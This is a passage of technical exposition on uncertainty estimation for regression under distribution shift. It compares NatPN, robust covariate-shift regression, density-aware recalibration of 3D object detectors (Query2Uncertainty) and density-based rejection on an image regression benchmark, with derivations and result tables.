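A harder test uses bicycle rental records to predict the number of rentals in an hour from 11 attributes. Charpentier and colleagues trained on summer data only and removed the attributes that reveal the time of year, then tested whether the model could detect that hours from other seasons were unlike the training data.

Each detection score in the table is an area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random summer hour gets a higher pseudo-count, or a lower variance between ensemble members, than a random hour from the other season. Random guessing gives a score of 50. The calibration error is a root sum of squares over nine probability levels, in percentage points.

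| Method | Error (rentals) | Calibration error | Winter | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential regression | 49.6 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 0.8 | 55.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 48.0 ± 2.8 | 5.9 ± 1.0 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| NatPN | 49.9 ± 1.4 | 2.0 ± 0.3 | 87.7 | 68.7 | 71.7 |

Evidential regression, the five-network ensemble and NatPN were about equally accurate. Evidential regression barely distinguished the seasons, while a single NatPN distinguished them at least as well as the ensemble did. NatPN's lead was substantial in winter, but in spring it was smaller than the 2.6-point uncertainty reported for its score.

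The lead over the ensemble also depends on the type of flow. Charpentier and colleagues write that flow type made little difference except in Poisson models of rental counts, but their Gaussian results for winter vary widely. With 16 features, eight-layer radial flows scored between 23 and 39 on the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection. Eight-layer masked autoregressive flows, which transform each feature depending on the features before it, scored between 51 and 57. The ensemble scored 42, so a radial flow would have done worse than the ensemble.

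These scores measure whether the counts rank unfamiliar inputs below familiar ones. They don't show whether the intervals in winter are wide enough, since the paper gives no prediction errors or coverage for the other seasons. A model can rank inputs well and still be poorly calibrated, even on familiar data. The Poisson version of NatPN detected every season better than the Gaussian version, with 96.7 for winter, but its calibration error was 31, compared with 2 for the Gaussian version.

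### Depth in rooms, churches and streets

For depth estimation, Charpentier and colleagues trained on indoor images from NYU Depth v2 and tested out-of-distribution detection on photographs of classrooms and churches and on street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. They compared only methods that train a single model, which excludes deep ensembles, and used one random seed. They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve.

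| Method | Error (cm) | Calibration error | Classrooms | Churches | Streets | Streets, using predicted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 47.0 | 4.0 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 84.9 | 98.1 |
| Evidential regression | 28.9 | 1.1 | 70.2 | 64.0 | 62.7 | 56.6 |
| NatPN | 29.7 | 1.1 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 93.2 | 98.9 |

NatPN detected all three kinds of unfamiliar image far better than evidential regression, with almost the same error and calibration on familiar rooms. The last column shows detection when images are ranked by the noise in the predicted target distribution instead of the pseudo-count. But by that measure MC dropout, which doesn't estimate density, detected street scenes almost perfectly. Predicted noise can rise on such images for reasons unrelated to density, as the plain network's widths did outdoors in Bui and Liu's depth experiment, so street scenes are a weak test of what the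 density contributes.

Computing the density added little time. A batch of four images took 137 milliseconds with NatPN, 130 with evidential regression and 650 with an ensemble of five.

An ensemble of NatPNs adds its members' pseudo-counts, so it falls back on the prior only when every member assigns the input a low density. Ensembling reduced the error on the concrete strength dataset from 5.8 to 4.8. But on kin8nm, a dataset of simulated robot-arm movements, it raised the calibration error from 2.0 to 5.5, so adding the counts did not reliably improve the uncertainty estimates.

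### Is a suitable prior too hard to choose?

Bui and Liu object that methods like NatPN depend on a prior that is difficult to choose, and the cubic example supports them. Even a seemingly neutral prior, the overall distribution of the training targets, fails there because the cubic's targets go beyond their training range. This prior has a variance of 1 in standardised units instead of 100. At $x = 6$ and a pseudo-count of 99, the standard deviation would then be 16 instead of 29, and the true value would be 3.5 standard deviations from the predicted mean. At zero density, it would be almost 9 standard deviations away.

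The Poisson model of bike rentals has a worse default. Charpentier and colleagues set the prior mean to one rental per hour with a count of 1. This default gives ten or more rentals a probability of about 0.1%, after averaging over the uncertainty in the rate. Yet the models' typical error was around 50 rentals, so ordinary hourly totals must often be far higher than ten. An input far from the training data would therefore get a confident prediction of almost no rentals. This problem would not show up in the detection scores, because they are computed only from the pseudo-count.

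Density-Regression also relies on an assumption about errors on unfamiliar inputs, because it fixes how fast the variance rises as the density falls and lets it rise without limit. With a prior, the assumption is at least in the units of the target. Someone predicting depths in a building knows roughly how large they can be and can set a default that covers them, but few people could say how much the variance should rise when feature density falls 1,000-fold.

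### A game against the worst case

The default in robust regression is the prediction that is safest when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The usual method for handling such covariate shift is importance weighting, which multiplies each training loss by $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016) argues that this method extrapolates heavily and can produce large errors, and proposes a model that keeps the uncertainty caused by the shift.

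Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, explain that a few training points with very large weights can dominate the fit, and that the standard error bounds require the squared weights to have a finite average. If the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian and the test inputs follow a wider one with the same mean, that average is infinite once the test variance reaches 2.

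The robust approach sets up a game between a predictor $\hat f(y\mid x)$ and an adversary $g(y\mid x)$, who chooses how the targets behave. The predictor tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the expected loss on test inputs relative to a base distribution $f_0$:

$$\min_{\hat f}\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{test}},\, y\sim g}\big[-\log \hat f(y\mid x) + \log f_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

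The adversary must choose a $g$ under which the averages of $y^2$ and $y\,\phi(x)$ on training inputs match those in the training data, where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of features. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* derives the solution when $f_0$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$.

For any fixed $g$, the best predictor is $g$ itself, and the expected loss is then minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $g$ and $f_0$. The order of the two players can be reversed here without changing the outcome. The adversary therefore picks the distribution closest to $f_0$ that still matches the training statistics. Writing $\delta(x,y)$ for those statistics, $c$ for their observed averages and $\theta$ for the Lagrange multipliers, this means minimising

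$$\int p_{\text{test}}(x)\int g\,\log\frac{g}{f_0}\,dy\,dx \;+\; \theta^\top\left(\int p_{\text{train}}(x)\int g\,\delta(x,y)\,dy\,dx - c\right)$$

The divergence carries the test density, because the game is about test inputs, and the constraint carries the training density, because only training inputs have known targets. Setting the derivative with respect to $g(y\mid x)$ to zero and dividing by $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ leaves their ratio in the exponent:

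$$\hat f(y\mid x) \propto f_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(-W(x)\,\theta^\top\delta(x,y)\big), \qquad W(x) = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

With the two statistics above, the exponent is quadratic in $y$, so the prediction is Gaussian. Collecting the terms in $y^2$ and $y$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2(x)} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + 2W(x)\,\theta_y, \qquad \frac{\mu(x)}{\sigma^2(x)} = \frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} - 2W(x)\,\theta_x^\top\phi(x)$$

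where $\theta_y$ is the multiplier for $y^2$ and $\theta_x$ the multipliers for $y\,\phi(x)$. The learned term and the base distribution each contribute an inverse variance, and the density ratio weights the learned one.

Training maximizes the expected log-likelihood on the test distribution but needs no test targets, because the gradients are averages over the training data of $\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - y^2$ and $(\mu - y)\,\phi(x)$. Test inputs enter only through $W$.

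The table again uses a learned mean of 2, a learned variance of 0.25, and a base distribution with mean 0 and variance 100.

| Ratio $W$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.60 | 20 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08 | 96 |

As in NatPN, both the mean and the width approach the default. But this model averages inverse variances instead of second moments, so a confident learned term keeps its influence at lower densities. The ratio has to fall to 1/400 before the two means have equal weight. For positive $\theta_y$, the variance never exceeds that of the base distribution.

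If the base distribution is infinitely wide, its terms vanish and the variance becomes the learned variance divided by the density ratio $W$. Density-Regression uses the same formula with $p(z)$ in place of $W$. It can thus be read as a robust regressor that has no base distribution to fall back on and assumes that test features are uniformly distributed.

### What a density ratio requires

The base distribution also limits the error in theory. The policy-evaluation work proves that the expected squared error on test inputs is at most

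$$mC\,[\,\dots] + (1-m)H$$

where $m$ is the share of test inputs with a nonzero ratio, the bracket collects the error terms from training, $C$ is an upper limit on $p_{\text{test}}/p_{\text{train}}$, and $H$ now denotes a limit on the base distribution's squared error. When no test input resembles the training data, $m$ is zero and the error is at most that of the default. The bound has less to offer under partial overlap. If training and test inputs follow Gaussians with the same variance but different means, every ratio is nonzero, so $m = 1$, but $p_{\text{test}}/p_{\text{train}}$ has no upper limit.

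In many dimensions, the ratio can make the model fall back too readily. Suppose there are 64 independent Gaussian features, and each shifts by half a standard deviation in the test data. The typical ratio at a test input is 0.88 for one feature, but $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, for all 64 together. With the variances in the last table, this modest shift gives a prediction with a mean of 0.24 and a variance of 88, which is almost the default. Liu and Ziebart acknowledge this problem in classification, where robust predictions can become nearly uniform. They replace $p_{\text{train}}$ in the ratio with a distribution between the training and test distributions, which encodes an assumption about how far the training data generalise. In their two-dimensional illustration, an intermediate choice had a lower loss on test data than using the test distribution itself, which is equivalent to importance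 weighting.

The ratio must also be estimated from data, for example by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. With equal numbers of each, the ratio is the classifier's probability of "training" divided by its probability of "test", so an input with a "training" probability of 0.2 has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

The experiments in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* show that estimation errors can undo the benefit. The task is to estimate how well a different decision rule would perform, using a log of past decisions and their rewards. Both the situations and the decisions can shift, so the full ratio has a factor for each. The experiments covered 1,260 combinations of datasets and shifts, and the table counts how often each group of methods had the lowest error.

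| Method | True ratio known | Ratio estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regression, full ratio | 607 | 161 |
| Robust regression, ratio for decisions only | 372 | 690 |
| Robust regression, ratio fixed at 1 | 93 | 84 |
| Ordinary reward model | 148 | 265 |
| Importance weighting | 40 | 60 |

Correcting for both shifts worked best with the true ratio, but with an estimated ratio it was usually better to ignore the shift in situations, because their density is harder to learn than the rule that produced the past decisions. The scores measure errors in the estimated average reward, not the accuracy of the predicted variances.

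A feature density $p(z)$ requires only the training inputs, so it can widen the prediction for the first unfamiliar input, before anyone knows that conditions have changed. A density ratio also requires inputs from the new conditions, though not their targets, and each later change requires a new ratio and further training of the model.

Without a shift, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, even in regions where the training set contains only a few points and the network may be badly wrong. A feature density is low in those regions, so it moves the prediction toward the default. The ratio can also discard a good prediction abruptly. Suppose the cubic's training inputs are uniform between −4 and 4 and the test inputs are uniform between −4 and 8. The true ratio is 1.5 up to $x = 4$ and zero beyond it. At $x = 4.01$ the model would predict the default mean of 0, although the true value is 64.5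 and the network's straight line would have been almost exact.

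## Recalibrating a 3D object detector with feature density

Density-Regression and NatPN both require training part of the model with the density in its formulas. An engineer with a finished model may prefer to keep its weights and correct only the variances, using held-out data. The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every variance by one learned constant. This works when all the variances are wrong by the same factor, but it treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. *Query2Uncertainty*, which Till Beemelmanns, Alexey Nekrasov and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in June 2026, makes the correction depend on feature density. The team applied it to detectors that locate vehicles, pedestrians and other objects around a car.

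### One feature vector per object

A 3D detector describes each object by its class and a box with a centre, three side lengths and a heading angle. The camera detector follows the design of *PETR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). It starts from learned anchor points in the space around the car and turns each one into a vector called an object query. Several network layers then update every query using information from all the camera images. After the last layer, small output networks predict an object's class and box from its query.

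The detectors in *Query2Uncertainty* have 900 queries with 256 components each. Each final query serves as the penultimate features $z$, but there is one vector per possible object instead of one per image. A density over queries can therefore flag a single unusual object in an ordinary street scene.

Another output network predicts a variance for each centre coordinate and each side length. It trains with the ordinary Gaussian loss, which does not force these variances to grow on unfamiliar inputs. For the heading angle, the network predicts the concentration of a von Mises distribution, the circular counterpart of a Gaussian. A higher concentration means a narrower distribution.

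### From log-density to a standard score

The team runs the trained detector over the training scenes and keeps the final queries that match real objects. For each of the ten classes, they fit a normalizing flow with 32 coupling layers to these queries. At test time, they combine the class densities $q_c$, weighted by each class's share $\omega_c$ of the matched queries:

$$\log q(z) = \log\sum_{c}\omega_c\, q_c(z)$$

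They then rescale the log-density so that the lowest 0.1% of training values fall at or below 0 and the highest 0.1% at or above 1, and clip values outside this range. Class-specific limits matter because the weights lower the density of rare classes. For a class with 0.1% of the matched queries, the weight lowers the log-density by 6.9. They then subtract the mean of the rescaled values on the calibration data and divide by their standard deviation. The result, $z_{\text{dens}}$, is negative for queries less familiar than average.

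Log-densities vary widely in high dimensions. Standardising them brings them to a manageable scale, but it doesn't make a small shift easier to distinguish from this ordinary variation.

Clipping discards information about extreme inputs. If the log-densities of familiar queries are normally distributed, the floor lies about 3.1 standard deviations below their mean. A pedestrian in unusual clothing and a query computed from pure noise could both fall below it and get the same score.

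### A correction with a ceiling

For each box quantity, the correction first applies a learned scale $a$ and offset $b$ to the variance, and then a factor that depends on the density:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = a\,\sigma^2 + b, \qquad \sigma'^2 = \hat\sigma^2\,\big(1 + \gamma\tanh(s\,z_{\text{dens}})\big)$$

Here $s$ is a single learned number and $\gamma$ is a constant set in advance. Low-density predictions have a negative $z_{\text{dens}}$ and widen only if the tanh is positive, so $s$ must be negative. The table shows the effect of $s = -0.5$ with $\gamma = 0.3$.

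| $z_{\text{dens}}$ | Factor for the variance | Factor for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| −1 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

With $s = +0.5$ the rows would swap, and the least familiar objects would get the narrowest predictions. For the heading angle, $s$ must be positive because the same formula multiplies the concentration.

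Nothing in the formula fixes the sign. The team learns $a$, $b$ and $s$ from familiar calibration data by minimising the miscalibration area,

$$\text{MCA} = \int_0^1 \left|\hat\pi(p) - p\right|dp$$

where $\hat\pi(p)$ is the share of targets inside the centred intervals with stated coverage $p$. The area is the average gap between stated and actual coverage, so a value of 4% means a typical gap of 4 percentage points.

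This measure provides only a weak signal for $s$, because overestimates and underestimates of the standard deviation cancel. Suppose that the errors are Gaussian, and that the predicted standard deviation is 10% too small for half the predictions and 10% too large for the other half. Each half alone would have an area of about 3 points, but together they have an area of only about 0.2. A calibrator that used the density to tell the halves apart could therefore lower the area by only about 0.2 points.

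The team uses $\gamma = 0.3$ for the camera detector and 0.15 for the LiDAR (laser scanner) detector, so the standard deviation can grow by at most 14% and 7%, respectively, however low the density falls. These limits prevent absurd widths like the factor of $10^{97}$ for a query in a gap between two clusters, but they also make the increase too small to correct large errors adequately. In the cubic example, a 14% increase would reduce the error at $x = 6$ from 18.7 predicted standard deviations to 16.4.

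For Gaussian errors that are $k$ times as large as the predicted standard deviation, the miscalibration area is

$$\text{MCA} = \left|\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan k - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

If $k$ is 1.14, the area is 4.2 points, and the camera detector's largest correction removes all of it. If $k$ is 3, the area is 29.5 points, and the same correction lowers it only to 26.9 points. The method therefore suits shifts that make a detector somewhat overconfident but not shifts that make its variances useless.

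### Driving scenes with simulated faults

The experiments use *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, radar and a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances as a cloud of points. The second detector in *Query2Uncertainty* replaces the camera encoder with SECOND, an encoder for point clouds, and keeps the rest of the design. The team fits the calibrators on 40% of the validation data and tests on the other 60%.

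*Query2Uncertainty* tests distribution shift on corrupted copies of the validation scenes from *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark that simulates ten faults at three severities. For example, snowfall ranges from 5 to 70 mm per hour, fog cuts visibility to between 300 and 50 metres, and the scanner loses half to seven-eighths of its 32 beams. The overall results in *Query2Uncertainty* are averages over five of these faults for the camera detector and six for the LiDAR detector. The averages exclude dropped camera frames and out-of-sync sensors.

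The team also plots query densities for increasingly overexposed camera images. The densities gradually fall as the images get brighter, so the flow responds to this fault.

### Calibration under corruption

The table gives the miscalibration area in percentage points, averaged over the corruptions, their severities, the object classes and twelve confidence thresholds. Both calibration methods fit separate parameters for each class.

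| Detector and quantity | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | With density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, centre | 5.10 | 3.78 | 3.55 |
| Camera, size | 6.23 | 4.23 | 4.22 |
| Camera, heading | 12.50 | 10.29 | 9.53 |
| LiDAR, centre | 6.36 | 5.26 | 4.04 |
| LiDAR, size | 6.33 | 5.10 | 3.94 |
| LiDAR, heading | 16.33 | 8.38 | 8.11 |

The density-aware method had the lowest error in every row, but the gains varied greatly. The error for the box's centre fell by 23% with LiDAR and 6% with cameras. The camera detector's error for box size barely changed. The team reports no spread between training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

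With the camera, the density already lowered the centre error from 1.69 to 1.54 on familiar data. Corruption then added 2.09 points with temperature scaling and 2.01 with the density, so the density prevented only about 4% of the increase. With LiDAR, corruption added 3.73 points without the density and 2.52 with it, so the density prevented about a third of the increase.

Fitting separate parameters for each class helped the camera detector more than adding the density did. Ordinary temperature scaling with one set of parameters for all classes had a centre error of 4.97. Separating the classes lowered it by 1.19 points, and adding the density lowered it by another 0.23. With a single set of parameters, adding the density raised the camera detector's size error from 6.05 to 6.91, which is worse than the uncalibrated detector's 6.23. A single calibrator covers both cars and traffic cones,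 and the common classes probably dominate its fit, whereas the error measure gives every class equal weight. Even on familiar data, a single temperature without the density raised the size error from 4.62 without calibration to 5.11.

The density-aware calibrator also has an offset that temperature scaling lacks, so some of the gain could come from the offset alone. The team did not report a run with $\gamma = 0$, which would isolate the offset's effect. The LiDAR centre error was 4.58 at $\gamma = 0.05$, 4.24 at 0.10 and 4.04 at 0.15. Extrapolating to $\gamma = 0$ gives an error of about 5, compared with 5.26 for temperature scaling, so most of the improvement probably came from the density. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.20 gave 4.03, so the ceiling barely increased the error on average over these corruptions.

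The average hides one clear failure. The next table gives the LiDAR centre error for each corruption.

| Corruption | Temperature scaling | With density |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 4.51 | 2.24 |
| Fog | 5.16 | 3.22 |
| Motion blur | 3.53 | 2.17 |
| Fewer laser beams | 5.95 | 5.26 |
| Fewer points | 4.79 | 2.39 |
| Spatial misalignment | 7.63 | 8.95 |

Under spatial misalignment, using the density made calibration worse than leaving the detector uncalibrated, which gave an error of 8.17. Beemelmanns and colleagues simulate this fault by rotating the point cloud by up to three degrees and shifting it in some of the frames. To a LiDAR-only detector, a slightly rotated street still looks like an ordinary street, but a three-degree rotation moves an object 30 metres away about 1.6 metres from its label. The relation between input and target has changed, as it did when the cubic was raised by 50,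 so a density over inputs can detect little of this change. This explains why the density did not improve calibration, but not why calibration became worse.

The area fell by 2.3 points under snow and by 2.4 with fewer input points. If the errors are Gaussian and the intervals are too narrow, the density can lower the area by at most 2.2 points by widening the standard deviation by 7%. The gains slightly exceed this limit, so either the errors were not Gaussian or the offset contributed the rest.

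Deep ensembles did surprisingly badly even on familiar data, with a centre error of 28.9 for the camera detector, compared with 4.4 for the uncalibrated variance network. The team ran six networks, grouped nearby boxes of the same class and averaged each group, which merges neighbouring objects in crowded scenes. They also calculated the variance only from the spread of the grouped boxes, leaving out the average noise estimate that the usual ensemble formula includes. The result shows that ensembles are hard to apply to detection, but it is not a fair test of the full formula.

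### From Boston to Singapore

The team also trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left and the buildings, vegetation and vehicles differ. Scaling by density reduced the centre error only from 8.58 to 8.44 and the size error from 7.47 to 7.36. The heading error fell somewhat more, from 9.77 to 9.16.

The remaining centre error is more than twice the average under simulated snow, fog and bad lighting. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Boston detector was trained on fewer scenes. Still, moving to another city is an ordinary shift for a car, and the density correction removed less than 2% of the error that remained after temperature scaling. The team suggests that geometric features change little between cities. If so, feature density would also change little, even though the detector's variances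 were badly calibrated in Singapore.

The same density helped much more with confidence scores, the estimated probability that each detection is a real object. The team either applies bounded factors to the scores or combines each score with $z_{\text{dens}}$ before fitting a step function (isotonic regression). In Singapore, adding the density to isotonic regression lowered the average gap between confidence and precision from 5.1 to 3.6 points. One likely reason is that the flows are trained only on queries that match real objects, so a low density can mean that a query describes no object. This is directly relevant to the confidence score but less useful for estimating the error in a real object's box.

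### A flow or a Gaussian mixture

The team compared its flows with the Gaussian mixture from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which estimates a classifier's uncertainty from feature density. According to *probly* (2026), this method fits one Gaussian per class to a trained network's features. Ten Gaussians with full 256-by-256 covariance matrices need about 658,000 numbers, which is consistent with the 0.7 million parameters reported for the mixture. The table shows errors on corrupted data, with each class calibrated separately.

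| | Camera, mixture | Camera, flow | LiDAR, mixture | LiDAR, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre error | 3.61 | 3.55 | 4.09 | 4.04 |
| Size error | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.05 | 3.94 |
| Heading error | 9.54 | 9.53 | 8.58 | 8.11 |
| Parameters | 0.7 million | 2.1 million | 0.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Time per batch of 300 | 0.58 ms | 8.99 ms | 0.58 ms | 8.99 ms |

The flow took 15 times as long as the mixture on an A100 graphics processor. Its nine milliseconds are not negligible in a car, since the dataset's cameras deliver a new image every 83 milliseconds and its LiDAR scanner a new sweep every 50. The extra time mostly brought only a small improvement. For the LiDAR detector's centre error, the mixture achieved 96% of the flow's gain over temperature scaling. The exception was the LiDAR heading, where the mixture did worse than temperature scaling (8.58 against 8.38) and only the flow did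 better.

The clipping and the tanh may explain why the two densities perform so similarly. The log densities from a flow and a mixture can differ by hundreds of units for a very unfamiliar query, but both end up at the same floor. The choice of density model would matter far more in Density-Regression, where every log unit changes the variance.

### Detections outside the score

The miscalibration area includes only detections that match a real object. In this benchmark, a detection matches if its predicted centre lies within two metres of the true centre on the ground plane. A car predicted three metres from its true position counts as a false detection, and its variance has no effect on the regression score. The score also excludes boxes that contain no object and objects that the detector missed.

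This rule can make a failing detector look well calibrated. If the position errors along both ground axes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 metres, only 39% of the predictions fall within two metres, and the standard deviation of their errors along each axis is 0.96 metres. A detector that predicted a standard deviation of about 0.96 metres would have nearly the right average width for the detections that count, although the standard deviation of all its errors is about twice as large. Under severe corruption, the rule therefore excludes many of the worst errors from the regression score, and these are the errors a density correction most needs to address.

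Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, address part of this problem for boxes in 2D images. They score poorly placed boxes separately from well-placed ones. Boxes that match no object have no true position, so for these they examine only how wide the predicted distribution is. In one of their detectors, about 53% of the output boxes were true positives, so scoring only those would have ignored nearly half the output. They also found that plain variance networks, without any density estimate, gave false boxes the widest predicted distributions on images of unfamiliar object types.

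Another approach avoids choosing a match at all. Hess, Petersson and Svensson (2022), in *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction*, point out that a box some distance from an object could be a correct detection with a poor variance or a false one, and that the matching rule decides which. They treat each prediction as an object that exists with probability $r_i$ and has density $p_i$ over its class and box. For two predictions and two real objects $y_1$ and $y_2$, the likelihood adds up both possible pairings:

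$$r_1p_1(y_1)\,r_2p_2(y_2) + r_1p_1(y_2)\,r_2p_2(y_1)$$

A prediction with no matching object contributes a factor of $1 - r_i$ instead, so confident false boxes lower the likelihood. A car predicted three metres from its true position would still count, and a wider variance would improve its score. Computing this measure on the corrupted scenes would show whether the density correction also helps with the large errors that the two-metre rule excludes.

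## Rejecting low-density inputs in image regression

The methods described so far use a density to change the prediction. Selective prediction can use feature density to determine which inputs to reject. The system computes an uncertainty score for each input, returns the prediction and its interval if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise rejects the input, perhaps passing it to a person. The image benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues tests this approach. Rejection doesn't change the intervals, so the results show whether low density identifies the inputs on which intervals fail.

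Work on selective prediction, such as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), often uses "coverage" for the share of inputs that receive a prediction. Here, "prediction rate" refers to that share, and "coverage" keeps its earlier meaning.

### The datasets and the procedure

The benchmark has eight main datasets and four variants. Each input is a 64 by 64 pixel image, and each target is a single number. Two of the main datasets are synthetic and have no distribution shift. In one, the target is the number of cells in a microscope image, and in the other it is the angle of a chair, between 0 and 90 degrees. Each of these two has a "tails" variant, whose training set covers only the middle of the target range, and a "gap" variant, whose training set covers only the two ends. The test sets of both variants cover the full range.

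The other six datasets contain real images. In one, networks predict a region's wealth from satellite images, with different African countries in the training and test sets. In another, they predict the volume of the heart's left ventricle, with larger volumes in the test set. In the remaining four, they predict how many pixels show a brain tumour, a skin lesion, cell nuclei or buildings. The skin images come from Austria for training and Australia for testing, and the aerial images of buildings come from Austin and Chicago for training and rural Tyrol for testing. The training and test images of nuclei come from different hospitals. The brain scans are split at random, so their shift is small.

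Every network is a ResNet34, a standard image network with 512 penultimate features. Gustafsson and colleagues calibrate its 90% intervals on validation images from the same source as the training images. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ and a target $y$, they compute

$$e = \max(L - y,\; y - U)$$

which is positive if the target lies outside. They then move both ends of every interval outward by the 90% quantile of $e$, or inward if that quantile is negative. Coverage on the validation images is then 90%, so a large shortfall on the test images must come from the shift.

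The density score comes from a Gaussian mixture with four components and full covariance matrices, fitted to the training features. The neighbour score is the average distance to the ten nearest training features, measured by the angle between vectors. The network's predicted variance serves as a simple baseline score. Each threshold is the 95% quantile of the score on the validation images, so about 5% of familiar images are rejected.

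### Coverage when every image gets an interval

When cell counts fell outside the training range, the best of the benchmark's five standard methods, an ensemble of five Gaussian networks, covered only 59% of the targets.

On the nuclei images from other hospitals, the intervals from a single Gaussian network covered 59% of the true values, and those from the Gaussian ensemble covered 55%. Quantile regression, which predicts the ends of the interval directly, covered 68%. Two simpler methods did much better. An ensemble of networks trained on squared error covered 81%, and conformal prediction, which here gives every image an interval of the same width, covered 84%.

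On familiar images, the Gaussian network's intervals averaged 1,212 pixels, wider than the 994 for conformal prediction. Its predicted variance probably fell on images from the new hospitals, since only 0.1% of them had a variance above the threshold that 5% of familiar images exceed.

### What rejection changed

The table shows coverage in percent for the single Gaussian network, with the prediction rate in parentheses.

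| Dataset | No rejection | Density | Neighbours | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 90.3 | 90.5 (95) | 90.0 (95) | 90.5 (96) |
| Cells, tails | 54.4 | 89.0 (54) | 85.9 (57) | 68.7 (69) |
| Cells, gap | 66.0 | 89.1 (49) | 87.4 (54) | 65.3 (97) |
| Chairs, no shift | 90.2 | 90.2 (97) | 90.2 (98) | 90.5 (96) |
| Chairs, tails | 62.3 | 90.2 (66) | 86.0 (70) | 64.8 (92) |
| Chairs, gap | 69.4 | 91.2 (65) | 91.2 (67) | 69.0 (98) |
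| Wealth | 84.5 | 85.1 (94) | 85.2 (93) | 84.7 (93) |
| Ventricle volume | 73.1 | 75.2 (71) | 73.5 (91) | 74.8 (69) |
| Brain tumours | 87.4 | 88.4 (97) | 89.1 (95) | 87.9 (98) |
| Skin lesions | 79.7 | 82.2 (85) | 81.3 (93) | 80.0 (78) |
| Nuclei | 58.9 | 59.6 (91) | 60.9 (85) | 58.9 (100) |
| Buildings | 69.9 | 76.5 (65) | 65.2 (84) | 72.6 (71) |

On the synthetic datasets, the density score worked almost perfectly. In both chair variants, about two thirds of the test angles lie within the training range. The density score accepts 97% of chair images when there is no shift, so a perfect detector with the same threshold would accept about 65% here. The actual rates were 66% and 65%, so rejecting a third of the images was appropriate. Predicted variance was hardly any higher in the gaps, and rejecting images by variance slightly lowered coverage there.

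On the real images, the density score raised coverage by 0.6 to 2.5 points on five datasets and by 7 points on the buildings dataset. Coverage stayed below 90% on every dataset.

### The images that were rejected

These figures also reveal how good the intervals were on the rejected images. If $C$ is the coverage on all images, $A$ the coverage on accepted images and $r$ the prediction rate, then the coverage on rejected images is

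$$\frac{C - rA}{1 - r}$$

The next table applies this to the density score. It also shows the share of all failed intervals (those that miss their target) that belonged to accepted images. If rejection were random, this share would equal the share of images accepted. The values are approximate because the published figures are averages over five networks.

| Dataset | Images accepted | Failed intervals accepted | Coverage on rejected images |
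|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, tails | 54% | 13% | 14% |
| Cells, gap | 49% | 16% | 44% |
| Chairs, tails | 66% | 17% | 9% |
| Chairs, gap | 65% | 19% | 29% |
| Wealth | 94% | 90% | 76% |
| Ventricle volume | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| Brain tumours | 97% | 90% | 51% |
| Skin lesions | 85% | 75% | 66% |
| Nuclei | 91% | 89% | 52% |
| Buildings | 65% | 51% | 57% |

The nuclei images are the clearest case of missed detections. The density score accepted 91% of them, but four in ten of the accepted intervals did not contain the true value. Whatever made the network fail on images from other hospitals barely lowered their feature density.

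On the ventricle images, the score responded to the shift, rejecting 29% of the images instead of the usual 5%. But the intervals were correct for most of the rejected images (68%), compared with 75% of the accepted ones, so the score was only slightly better than chance at identifying incorrect intervals. With the Gaussian ensemble, a density score rejected 35% of the ventricle images and raised coverage from 79.6% to 79.8%.

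An input can be unlike the training data and still be easy to predict. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* illustrates this with a classifier that has one input variable. If the training data lie close to the boundary between two classes, the classifier also does well far from it, where the classes are easy to tell apart. But it does badly near the boundary if the training data lie only at the extremes. The test inputs are far from the training data in both cases, so distance alone does not show whether the classifier will do badly.

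On the buildings, the result depended heavily on how the score was computed. The neighbour score lowered coverage from 70% to 65%, because the intervals contained the true value for about 95% of the images it rejected. With the same network and number of neighbours, using straight-line distance instead of angles gave 82% coverage at a prediction rate of 64%. Using eight mixture components instead of four raised coverage from 77% to 85%, while the prediction rate fell only from 65% to 62%.

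Gustafsson and colleagues found no consistent trend across datasets for either change, so an engineer would not know which version to choose without labelled images from the new conditions. They do not explain the gap between synthetic and real images, but suggest that real images may need better density models.

The rejection rate can be measured without labels, so a sudden rise is a useful warning, but the rate does not measure how serious the problem is. The density score rejected only 9% of the nuclei images, where coverage was worst, and 29% of the ventricle images, where coverage was 14 points higher.

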